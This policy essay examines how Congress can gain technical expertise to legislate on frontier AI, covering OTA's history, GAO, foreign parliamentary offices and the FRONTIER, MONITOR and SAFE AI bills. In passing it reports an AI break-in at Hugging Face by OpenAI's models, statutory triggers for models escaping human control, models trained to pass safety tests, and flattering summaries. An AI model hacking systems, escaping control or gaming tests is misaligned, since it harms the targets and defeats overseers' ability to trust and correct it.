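A senator who has never used a chatbot can still judge an AI bill well with the right help. Suppose a company testifies that its new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. A good committee aide would ask which version the company tested, what tools the testers had and how hard they tried to make the model succeed. An adviser with no stake in the answer could explain whether the tests were sound. Both would need to see the results, which companies often withhold in part, and have time to study them before the vote.

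### Staff, money and lobbyists

Few members of Congress could do this work themselves. In *The Governance of American Innovation*, Graves counts three scientists, nine engineers and 194 lawyers among the 541 members of the 2021–2022 Congress. Graves doesn't think every member should be an expert, since nobody could master every subject that comes to a vote. Members rely on aides, and the aides with the deepest knowledge usually work for committees.

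Congress cut those committee staffs by 38% between 1981 and 2015, according to a 2019 National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) study cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The number of hearings fell by 63% over roughly the same period. Meanwhile, according to Graves's figures for the two chambers, the staff of party leaders grew from 106 in 1977 to 366 in 2020. Graves argues that these changes moved decisions from specialists to political operatives.

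House members' offices have little money for specialists. Each member may hire 18 permanent staff, whose minimum salary the House set at $45,000 in 2022. In fiscal 2026 members shared $850 million for running their offices, or about $1.9 million each. If a member hired all 18 people and spent the whole sum on pay, the average salary would be $107,000, and in practice it is lower because the money also covers travel, rent and mail. A machine-learning specialist can earn several times as much at an AI company. A bill that appropriators released in December 2026 would raise the total to $1.075 billion and also give House committees much more (Nehls 2026, *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR*). The same hypothetical average would then be about $135,000.

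Much of the outside help comes from the industry. Moran (2026) writes in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is roughly 360 lobbyists. They often know a subject well, and an overworked aide may have nobody else to call. But an aide who relies on them can't easily tell what they have left out.

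### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress once had its own agency for checking technical claims, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 1963, as President Kennedy was committing the government to a supersonic airliner, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program." Congress passed the law creating the OTA in October 1972, the year after it cancelled the airliner. During the House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher said members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies.

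The law put OTA under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The board, OTA's director, or the chair of any congressional committee could request a study, and a chair could do so on behalf of the committee's minority. Government departments had to give OTA the information it asked for, and the board could issue subpoenas. The law barred OTA from running its own laboratories or test facilities.

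Princeton University's *The Assessment Process* describes how the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) handled requests for studies. Staff checked whether OTA had the resources and whether members of both parties were interested, and the board decided whether to proceed. For each major study, OTA assembled a panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome, which met two or three times. OTA did not seek consensus from the panel and remained responsible for the conclusions. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board authorised its release. OTA sent the report first to the committee that had requested it, then sent a summary to all members of Congress, and then made the report public.

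By one account, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a staff of about 200. Two-thirds were researchers, and 58% of the researchers had doctorates. Many joined on temporary contracts for a single study, which let OTA change its expertise as its subjects changed. In fiscal 1995 it cost $21.3 million, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Over two decades it produced around 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

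### The polygraph study

In 1983 the Reagan administration was expanding its use of polygraphs, or lie detectors, and wanted to be able to penalise employees who refused a test. That February, the House Committee on Government Operations asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to review the scientific evidence. OTA's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, published that November, found some evidence that polygraphs could help in investigating a particular crime, though with many errors. It found too little research to establish that they worked for screening large numbers of employees.

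Suppose 10 of an agency's 10,000 employees are leaking secrets, and a polygraph is right about 90% of people, guilty or innocent. Screening everyone would catch 9 leakers but also flag 999 innocent employees, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people flagged would be guilty. If investigators instead tested ten suspects, five of them guilty, about nine in ten of those flagged would be guilty. A legislator who knew only that the test was "90% accurate" could easily vote for the wrong policy, and could make the same mistake about an AI system that scans millions of people for signs of fraud.

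The administration suspended its polygraph plan for federal employees in 1984, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff. OTA's study gave opponents a respected summary of the evidence, but unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned on the issue for years, so it is impossible to say how much the study changed the outcome. The study does show that OTA could answer a well-defined question in nine months.

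### Slowness, duplication and bias

Most full assessments by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took one to two years, and both critics and supporters complained about this. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived "well after the decisions had been made." OTA's defenders replied that its staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote shorter papers while the long studies were under way.

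The complaint would be more serious for AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold (five doublings) during an 18-month study, nearly sixfold during a nine-month study and about 9% in two weeks. An office that advised on AI would have to revise its factual findings constantly, but its explanations of how a test works, or why a screening tool flags innocent people, would stay accurate much longer.

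Critics also charged that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. In the 1995 debate, Representative Ron Packard, who managed the House bill that cut its funding, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but said others could do the same work. He named the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed accountants rather than scientists and that CRS was already busy. The engineer Jon Peha later pointed out that the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, usually try to agree on a recommendation. Members of Congress often want a trustworthy list of options instead, so that they can decide for themselves.

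Events mostly supported Inouye. GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had published only 16 by April 2020. The other agencies could perhaps have taken over the work sooner, but Congress gave them little money to do so.

The most damaging charge against OTA was political bias. In 1984 it published a paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of setting out to discredit the plan, and Senator Jesse Helms later called OTA's work on it "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former member of Congress, replied that OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, which favours Holt's view but does not settle whether every OTA study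 was fair.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) traces the suspicion to OTA's early years. By 1977 a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency, and the board's Republican vice chair had resigned. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of partisan fights, and the board stopped choosing OTA's staff and advisory panels. When the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the missile defence paper, it refused. By 1988 an Associated Press headline called the office a "nonpartisan player".

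Balanced panels cannot remove every value judgement. Richard Sclove, a critic of OTA's methods, argued that someone still has to choose which effects to study and how to weigh them. An AI assessment that measured job losses but not the medicines AI might discover could be accurate and still favour one side.

OTA closed on 29 September 1995, after Republicans had won both chambers on a promise to cut Congress's own costs. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the closure to a lack of demand. Requests had to go through committee chairs, so most of the members who voted on OTA's budget had never asked it for anything and had little reason to defend it. Party politics and the wish to save money clearly mattered too.

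### What Congress uses now

GAO has since built a substantial replacement. Its science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). In that time it published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page briefings, which take about three months each. It can also answer some questions within 24 hours. By its own assessment, GAO has substantially closed the gaps in technical support that NAPA identified in 2019.

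AI is only part of the team's job. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 finished or continuing assessments, on subjects ranging from wind farms to water sensors. Eight have AI in their titles, including studies of AI in drug development and of the environmental effects of generative AI. None of the titles mentions automated AI research or loss of control, the subjects that matter most in a fast takeoff. GAO devotes at least 95% of its resources to work that Congress requests or requires, so the gap may reflect what legislators have wanted to know.

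The team is also vulnerable to budget cuts. The House proposed giving GAO $415.4 million for fiscal 2026, about half of its previous appropriation (National Taxpayers Union, *Cutting Congress's Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake*). Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reported that the agency's technology assessments could disappear. Congress kept the budget flat instead, but costs rose, and GAO as a whole expected to have 10% fewer staff in fiscal 2027 than at the end of fiscal 2024. A bill released in November 2026 would increase GAO's funding by nearly 6% (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*).

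CRS serves every member, and its analysts can explain existing law or summarise research quickly, but they rarely spend a year investigating one technology. NAPA therefore proposed a small office to help committees recruit technical advisers and watch for new developments. It wanted to strengthen what it called Congress's "absorptive capacity", the ability to understand and use the information it already receives. Takano (2024), a California Democrat who has campaigned to bring back OTA, told a House subcommittee that Congress had given GAO and CRS more money but never created the advisory office.

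In October 2026 Takano and four colleagues, including one Republican, introduced a bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. That deadline addresses the old complaint that OTA was slow, and quick answers might also win over members who never used it. But in two weeks the office could explain existing evidence without gathering much that is new. The bill specifies no funding, and the most recent request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget after adjusting for inflation.

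Congress could also reopen the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) without a new statute, because it never repealed the 1972 law that created the office. Congress would only have to fund it and appoint a board. The law still bars OTA from operating its own test facilities, so a revived OTA would probably have to pay others to test AI models.

### Who pays for borrowed experts

The revived office could employ scientists and engineers for up to a year while they are on leave from universities or companies. Several fellowship programmes already place specialists in congressional offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run one since 1973, and TechCongress has placed computer scientists and other technologists since 2016.

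Congress usually doesn't pay these fellows. Scientific societies fund many of the AAAS fellows, and charitable foundations support TechCongress. Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of AAAS fellows working on AI. It also reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic.

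Donors who fund these fellowships can influence which kinds of expert are available to congressional offices, even if they never speak to a fellow. A foundation worried about human extinction will probably recruit different people from a company worried about regulation, and neither has much reason to recruit specialists in areas such as AI and housing benefits. The payments don't show that any fellow gave slanted advice. The programmes say that funders do not direct the fellows' work, and congressional offices choose whom to accept.

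Fellows also tend to leave after a year or two, just as they have learned how Congress works. Congress could avoid both problems by paying for permanent posts. A hundred specialists at $150,000 each, including benefits, would cost $15 million a year, which is less than 2% of GAO's appropriation.

### Parliamentary offices in Europe

Several European parliaments set up technology offices partly on OTA's example and kept them after OTA closed. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with outside donations, and Parliament later took over its funding. Germany's Bundestag has had an Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) since 1990. The European Parliament's version, STOA, dates from 1987.

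| Body | Who does the work | Who chooses the subjects | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's science team | Permanent staff | Mainly committees, with some studies on GAO's own initiative | Full assessments and two-page briefings |
| CRS | Permanent staff | Any member or committee, for individual requests | Confidential answers and public reports |
| POST (Britain) | A small staff and visiting doctoral students | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Short, peer-reviewed briefings |
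| TAB (Germany) | A research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract | The Bundestag's research committee | Long studies and some rapid papers |
| STOA (EU) | A small secretariat and outside researchers | A panel of members of the European Parliament | Studies that set out policy options |

TAB has shown that such an office can respond quickly. The Bundestag's research committee asked it to examine ChatGPT in early 2023, and it delivered a substantial background paper that April, in time for a public hearing. TAB could do this because the contract with the institute in Karlsruhe gives it a standing team, whereas a parliament that started recruiting after ChatGPT appeared would still have been hiring.

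It is harder to say whether these offices improve legislation. The European Parliament has STOA and passed the AI Act, while Congress has no equivalent office or law. But the two also differ in their parties, courts and lobbying rules. POST's briefings are much cheaper than OTA's reports and easier for a busy MP to finish, but they are too short to settle a serious dispute about whether a company's safety tests are adequate.

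### Why Loper Bright asks more of Congress

The US Supreme Court made technical expertise in Congress more valuable in June 2024, when it overturned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 ruling, courts generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what such a law means.

Suppose Congress required developers to prevent "unreasonable risks" from "advanced AI", and an agency decided that this covered models a company used only internally. Under *Chevron*, a court would probably have accepted the agency's view if the text was ambiguous. Now that *Chevron* has been overruled, a company can argue that the better reading covers only models on public sale, and the judge must decide. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming internal deployment in the law, but the drafters would have to know that the question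 mattered.

A statute doesn't have to contain every technical detail. The Supreme Court has accepted that Congress may expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in a rule, within constitutional limits. Congress can therefore leave a compute threshold to an agency if it says so clearly. Legislators still need to understand enough to judge which details will change and how much freedom the agency should have over them.

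The German Marshall Fund's *Can American Democracy Rise to the Competitiveness Challenge?*, written before the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, warned that ending the doctrine would push Congress to legislate on AI too early. It favored having agencies apply existing law first while Congress learned from the results. At the Supreme Court hearing, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example, saying that Congress "can hardly see a week in the future." The worry is a legal version of the Collingridge dilemma, because a vague law may now fail in court, while a precise one written early may describe the technology wrongly.

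Couchman and Owens, in *Building Up Congress*, a guide from the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity, welcome the ruling because they think agencies had taken over Congress's job. They accept that Congress may need more resources, but argue that committees could do much more with the staff they have. They also suggest asking think tanks and trade associations to help with drafting at little or no cost, but members would then be relying on organisations with a direct interest in the wording. A trade association that helped draft an AI law, for example, would have a strong incentive to notice an ambiguity and not mention it.

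### Whether officials use evidence

Better advice will not improve laws if politicians ignore it. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini tested whether Brazilian municipal officials ignore research. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to give up tickets in a prize draw to learn the results of studies. They valued larger studies more, and they changed their beliefs after seeing the findings.

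The other experiment covered 1,818 municipalities. The researchers invited randomly selected mayors to a short session on evidence that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes on time. More than a year later, learning about this research had made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, an increase of about a third. This is a large effect for a single meeting. But the letters were cheap and simple and had no organised opponents, unlike rules for frontier models.

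In an experiment described in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Max Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned just under a hundred congressional offices either to a programme that connected them with researchers on child and family policy or to a comparison group. The researchers received training, learned what the offices were working on and answered their requests. Afterwards, offices in the programme valued research more as a way to understand issues and introduced about 23% more bills that drew on research evidence.

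The congressional study measured the use of research by identifying bills with language about it, such as requirements for evaluation. A bill can contain this language and still rest on a misunderstanding, and most bills never become law. Still, legislators' offices made more use of research when they could call a researcher who already understood what they needed, which suggests that part of the problem is practical.

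In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians figures comparing providers of public services. The politicians often misread the figures when the correct answer contradicted their views on private provision. More evidence increased this bias, though the researchers had expected it to have the opposite effect. An expert office could therefore help most before parties take firm positions on a question. Both American parties are still divided internally over rules for frontier AI, so many legislators may not have settled views.

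There is some evidence that officials want help with AI. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Many said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The survey measured how prepared these officials felt, not what they knew, and it provides little evidence about members of Congress. Nobody appears to have tested a representative sample of national legislators on basic facts about AI, and few legislators would have much reason to take such a test.

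### Legislatures and executive AI institutes

Most of the new government expertise on frontier AI is in the executive branch. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute has hired technical staff from leading AI companies and universities, at salaries well above usual civil service rates, and tested models before their release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work on a smaller budget.

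There are good reasons to put testing in an institute outside the legislature. Testing requires expensive computers, secure facilities and engineers who work with new models every week. An institute can also consult government weapons scientists about whether a model could help build a weapon. Legislatures that built their own versions would compete for the same few hundred specialists. Companies may also be more willing to share an unreleased model with one secure institute than with an office that answers to 535 politicians.

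But an institute in the executive branch answers to the government of the day. In 2025 Britain announced that its renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as proof that American AI "dominates". The test results may have been sound, but a legislator would still want someone independent to check whether the government had chosen tests that suited its message, which is much the same problem Mosher described in 1972.

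Legislatures can review the institutes' work without building similar laboratories. Congress already has this kind of arrangement for the budget. The Treasury and other departments hold most of the data, but the Congressional Budget Office makes its own estimates, which members can use to challenge the president's. Similarly, an AI office with 30 or 40 specialists could read the institutes' results, question their methods and pay outside testers to repeat the most important experiments.

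This would work only if the office had a legal right to the evidence. The 1972 law entitled OTA to information from government departments, but an AI company could refuse a request unless the board issued a subpoena. A new law could require CAISI to share its findings with cleared congressional staff, and require developers to give those staff the same reports they give CAISI. Intelligence committees already work this way with classified material. Their members can act on what they read but often can't explain their reasons in public, so the rest of Congress and the voters have to take much on trust.

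## Rules set in advance, delegated powers and faster deliberation

A legislature can do some of its work before an emergency begins. Legislators can pass a rule that takes effect when a test gives a certain result, or let an agency act when the legislature can't. They can also require companies to report their findings, so that a later vote starts from better evidence. These measures allow the democratic decision and the action to happen at different times, but each leaves an important choice to someone outside the legislature.

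### Disclosure laws

Disclosure laws shorten the time it takes to notice and understand a problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office may pass these reports to the legislature, but the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

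New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office to oversee large developers and publish an annual report. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the changes Governor Hochul negotiated removed the ban.

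Neither law lets the state stop a release. Under SB 53, the state can penalise a company for breaking the promises in its own framework, so a company that promises little is unlikely to be penalised. This weakness matters because CSIS sees signs of a consensus forming around such frameworks. The July 2026 version of the federal FRONTIER Act would have let an official set minimum requirements for such frameworks.

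In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They pointed to that summer's incidents, which happened while SB 53 was in force. But disclosure laws mainly exist to inform later decisions, so a fairer test is whether Californian legislators learned anything they would otherwise have missed. Outsiders can't yet judge that, because the state's first anonymised summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027.

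Some federal bills would produce evidence for Congress. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing programme to give legislators data for oversight. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop later models by themselves. Their ability to do so is the best early sign of a fast takeoff.

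### A trigger rule from start to finish

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the detailed trigger rule in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill and may have changed the details, but the July version shows what such a rule has to specify.

The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", where "imminent" means "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

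Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed private evaluator, which can see unredacted records at any time. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary can suspend the model's development, its release or the company's own use of it. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Violating an order can cost a company $10 million a day.

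A company can appeal an order by demanding an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify it. The company can then go to federal court. Congress receives a copy of every order.

If an evaluator reached its conclusion on a Monday, the Secretary would have the referral by Thursday and could suspend the model on Friday. The hypothetical legislature described earlier needed 33 months to get from the first signs of a problem to a working law. Under the trigger rule, Congress would have debated the principle beforehand, and would have another 135 days to decide whether to adopt a more permanent measure if both orders ran their full length.

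The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how vague the wording is. It fits two items on the list, but it may never have threatened 50 lives or a billion dollars, and the Secretary can't tell from the word "impending" whether a worse attack must be days or months away. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI criticises Californian and federal proposals for leaving their triggers undefined, and asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures.

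The evaluators also have mixed incentives, because companies hire their own evaluators and an evaluator that makes a referral might lose a client. To counter this, the bill would revoke the licence of an evaluator whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the market for these evaluators would take years to set up.

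A company that kept its best models for its own research and sold very little would stay below $5 billion in revenue, however much it spent, so it would not need a licensed evaluator examining it continuously. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary could still issue an order against it. Davidson worries about a case much like this one, in which a company makes rapid progress out of public view.

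The Secretary could also receive a referral and do nothing. The July version made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so no other agency could act instead. A rule that automatically suspended any model that failed a specified test would remove this discretion. But companies could train their models to pass the test, and if dangerous models are rare, most of those that failed might be harmless, as with polygraph screening. The risk of suspending harmless models is a good reason for orders to expire and for companies to have a right of appeal.

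### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Legislators like to base thresholds on training compute because a company can calculate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is that for every word or fragment of a word in the training data, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion fragments, therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold in both SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act.

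The threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, an ability that needs C₀ operations today will need C₀ × 2^(−t/8) after t months. A dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a developer could build it and stay well below the legal limit. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving, so the computation needed could fall by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 28 in two years.

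An agency can update a training-compute threshold without a new vote in Congress, but only within the powers that Congress gives it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, requires an official to review the threshold at least every two years and account for gains in efficiency. However, the official may only raise the threshold, which would spare ordinary models but can't bring in a dangerous model trained with less computation. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and lets the Commission move it in either direction. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model trained with less computation if its capabilities are comparable.

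The July bill combined compute with revenue and spending. Rep. Obernolte's office says this would let smaller companies build new technology without unnecessary paperwork. It would also exempt a small company that trained a cheap model to imitate a leading model's answers.

Compute is more useful for deciding which models need testing than for deciding which ones are dangerous. Test results are closer to what legislators care about, but they arrive after the model is built, when the company may already be using it internally.

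### Sunset clauses and state laws

A sunset clause sets a date for the next decision on a rule, so that the rule doesn't survive for decades after the reasons for it have changed, as the American ban on supersonic flight over land did. It doesn't save time in an emergency.

Legislators don't always reconsider a law when it is due to expire. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in early 2006. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers lapsed on schedule in 2022. America's 1994 ban on assault weapons expired after ten years because Congress didn't renew it.

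Deadlock normally leaves an existing law in force, but a law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it. An AI safety law could therefore expire in the middle of a fast takeoff if Congress is too divided to renew it. Legislators could reduce this risk by putting an expiry date only on the provisions that become outdated quickly, such as a compute threshold, and making the reporting duties permanent.

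Sunset clauses also matter when a federal law stops states from passing their own. According to LawAI, Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support such a bill before Trahan agreed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with the discussion draft the two released in June 2026, which would have overridden those laws for three years. In their July bill, the override had no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would restrict states permanently and take effect at once, years before the federal system meant to replace state oversight would be ready. By December, neither Trahan's revised bill nor its two main rivals overrode stronger state laws, so states could still add to the federal rules if those turned out to be weak.

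### Three federal bills compared

Hashim and colleagues explain that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who does the testing and whether a company needs permission before releasing a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
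| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator must approve it before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Timing | In the July version, 180 days to write the main rules | Approval comes before each release | Emergency powers start almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

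The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most direct evidence because their own staff would test models before internal or external deployment. It would also make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. The sponsors published an outline and asked experts for comments before releasing a draft. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said it was vital for Congress to move swiftly and to "get it right".

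Hashim considers the 18-month wait the bill's biggest weakness because AI is advancing so quickly. The emergency powers would only partly cover the gap, because officials would have to recognise an emergency before most of the testing system existed.

A law that requires testing or approval must also specify what happens when the evaluator is late. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a framework OpenAI proposed in June that would let developers release a model if the evaluator missed its deadline. Suppose evaluators can examine two models a month and companies submit three. After a year, 12 models would be waiting. Under OpenAI's rule, companies could release them without a completed evaluation. If the law required approval first, the models would have to wait, and officials would be pressured to approve them after a quick look. A shortage of staff therefore leads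 to either unchecked releases or an unplanned slowdown, and Congress should choose between them deliberately.

### Capture and executive overreach

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic agreed to revise the bill after safety advocates reacted angrily (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

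Companies have a legitimate reason to suggest wording, since they know how their systems work. But a company's finished draft is most attractive to legislators in a crisis, when they have the least time to read it. Advocates could object to Anthropic's text in October because somebody had leaked it and no vote was imminent. Publishing draft emergency laws well in advance would give critics the same chance to object without a leak.

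Presidents and ministers can misuse a power to block model releases, for example by favouring political allies or punishing a company that criticises the government. But the executive can already act against models without a law designed for that purpose. The Office of Rep. Lieu described how the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing system would, in effect, formalise what the Trump administration already does.

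American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* warns that without a clear statute, both government and developers may be unsure how to manage advanced AI. A new law could limit the executive as well as empower it, by requiring written findings, expiry dates and access to a court. The July FRONTIER Act did all of this. Its limits depend on courts being willing to enforce them quickly, but judges often defer when the government claims national security is at stake.

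### The Habermas Machine

People still have to deliberate about rules set in advance. The FRONTIER Act shows that this deliberation can be fairly quick without special technology. In the seven weeks between the discussion draft and the bill, the sponsors took in criticism and narrowed a 269-page text. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, credited advice from researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving it. But the discussion was among specialists, and few voters would have known about it.

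Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind have tested whether AI can help ordinary people find common ground. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes their "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from reasoned exchange among equals.

People in small groups privately wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these rankings to simulate an election between the drafts. The members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

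More than 5,000 people in Britain took part across all the experiments. In one with 439 participants, people preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by an average of eight percentage points, roughly the effect of four people in a hundred changing sides. The researchers found no such convergence when participants only read one another's opinions. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

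The human mediators did almost as well, since the preference for the machine's statements was only 56%. The machine's advantage is that it can serve thousands of groups at once. Newer models would probably write better statements, so the 2024 system's results likely understate what AI mediators can do now.

The experiment's other limits depend less on the model's quality. The machine did not check facts, and none of the participants had to live with the result. A group can also agree on a general statement because the statement avoids the difficult part. Most people might accept that "companies should test powerful AI carefully" but disagree about who should be able to stop a release and what evidence they would need.

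### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly brings together a randomly selected group that resembles the wider population, gives its members time to hear from experts and asks them for recommendations. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, an assembly of 60 residents spent three weekends discussing AI. They showed that people without technical training could form considered views on it. But negotiators had already settled the AI Act, the main European law on AI, the previous December, so the assembly could no longer influence it.

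Taiwan involved its public earlier and passed a law quickly. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 people, and about 450 of those who responded met online for a day to discuss misinformation and fraud, including advertisements that used AI to impersonate celebrities. About four months later, in July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with new duties for platforms that carry advertising. However, officials had already been working on fraud for some time, and the problem was an easy one, with visible victims and few people willing to defend the scammers.

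Assemblies rarely have more than 200 members because they need facilitators, venues and payments for members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could extend deliberation to tens of thousands of people. AI could prompt participants to reflect before they answer, summarise their contributions and keep discussion civil, while leaving the conclusions to them. Each extra participant would add little cost, since the price of running AI for comparable tasks has been falling about tenfold a year.

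Summaries can also do damage at that scale. Enríquez and colleagues point out that language models tend to underrepresent minority views and to flatter their users, which can make extreme opinions more extreme. If 10,000 people contribute and 300 share an unusual objection, a summary may omit it, and nobody will have read all the contributions to notice. Before anyone votes, an assembly could guard against this by asking people in the minority whether they recognise their argument in the summary.

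### What AI can and cannot speed up

AI can shorten the preparation for a decision by translating testimony, comparing amendments, summarising thousands of public comments and producing a first draft of a bill. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), an overview of a handbook, describes a chapter by Serge Sharoff on how AI can put official language into plain words and help citizens turn their everyday experience into arguments that officials will recognise. This could save time and bring in people whom a hearing would normally exclude.

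Enríquez and colleagues think that understanding other perspectives and changing one's beliefs "cannot be compressed" without losing what makes deliberation valuable. They want AI to reduce the effort of getting information but not the effort of thinking about it.

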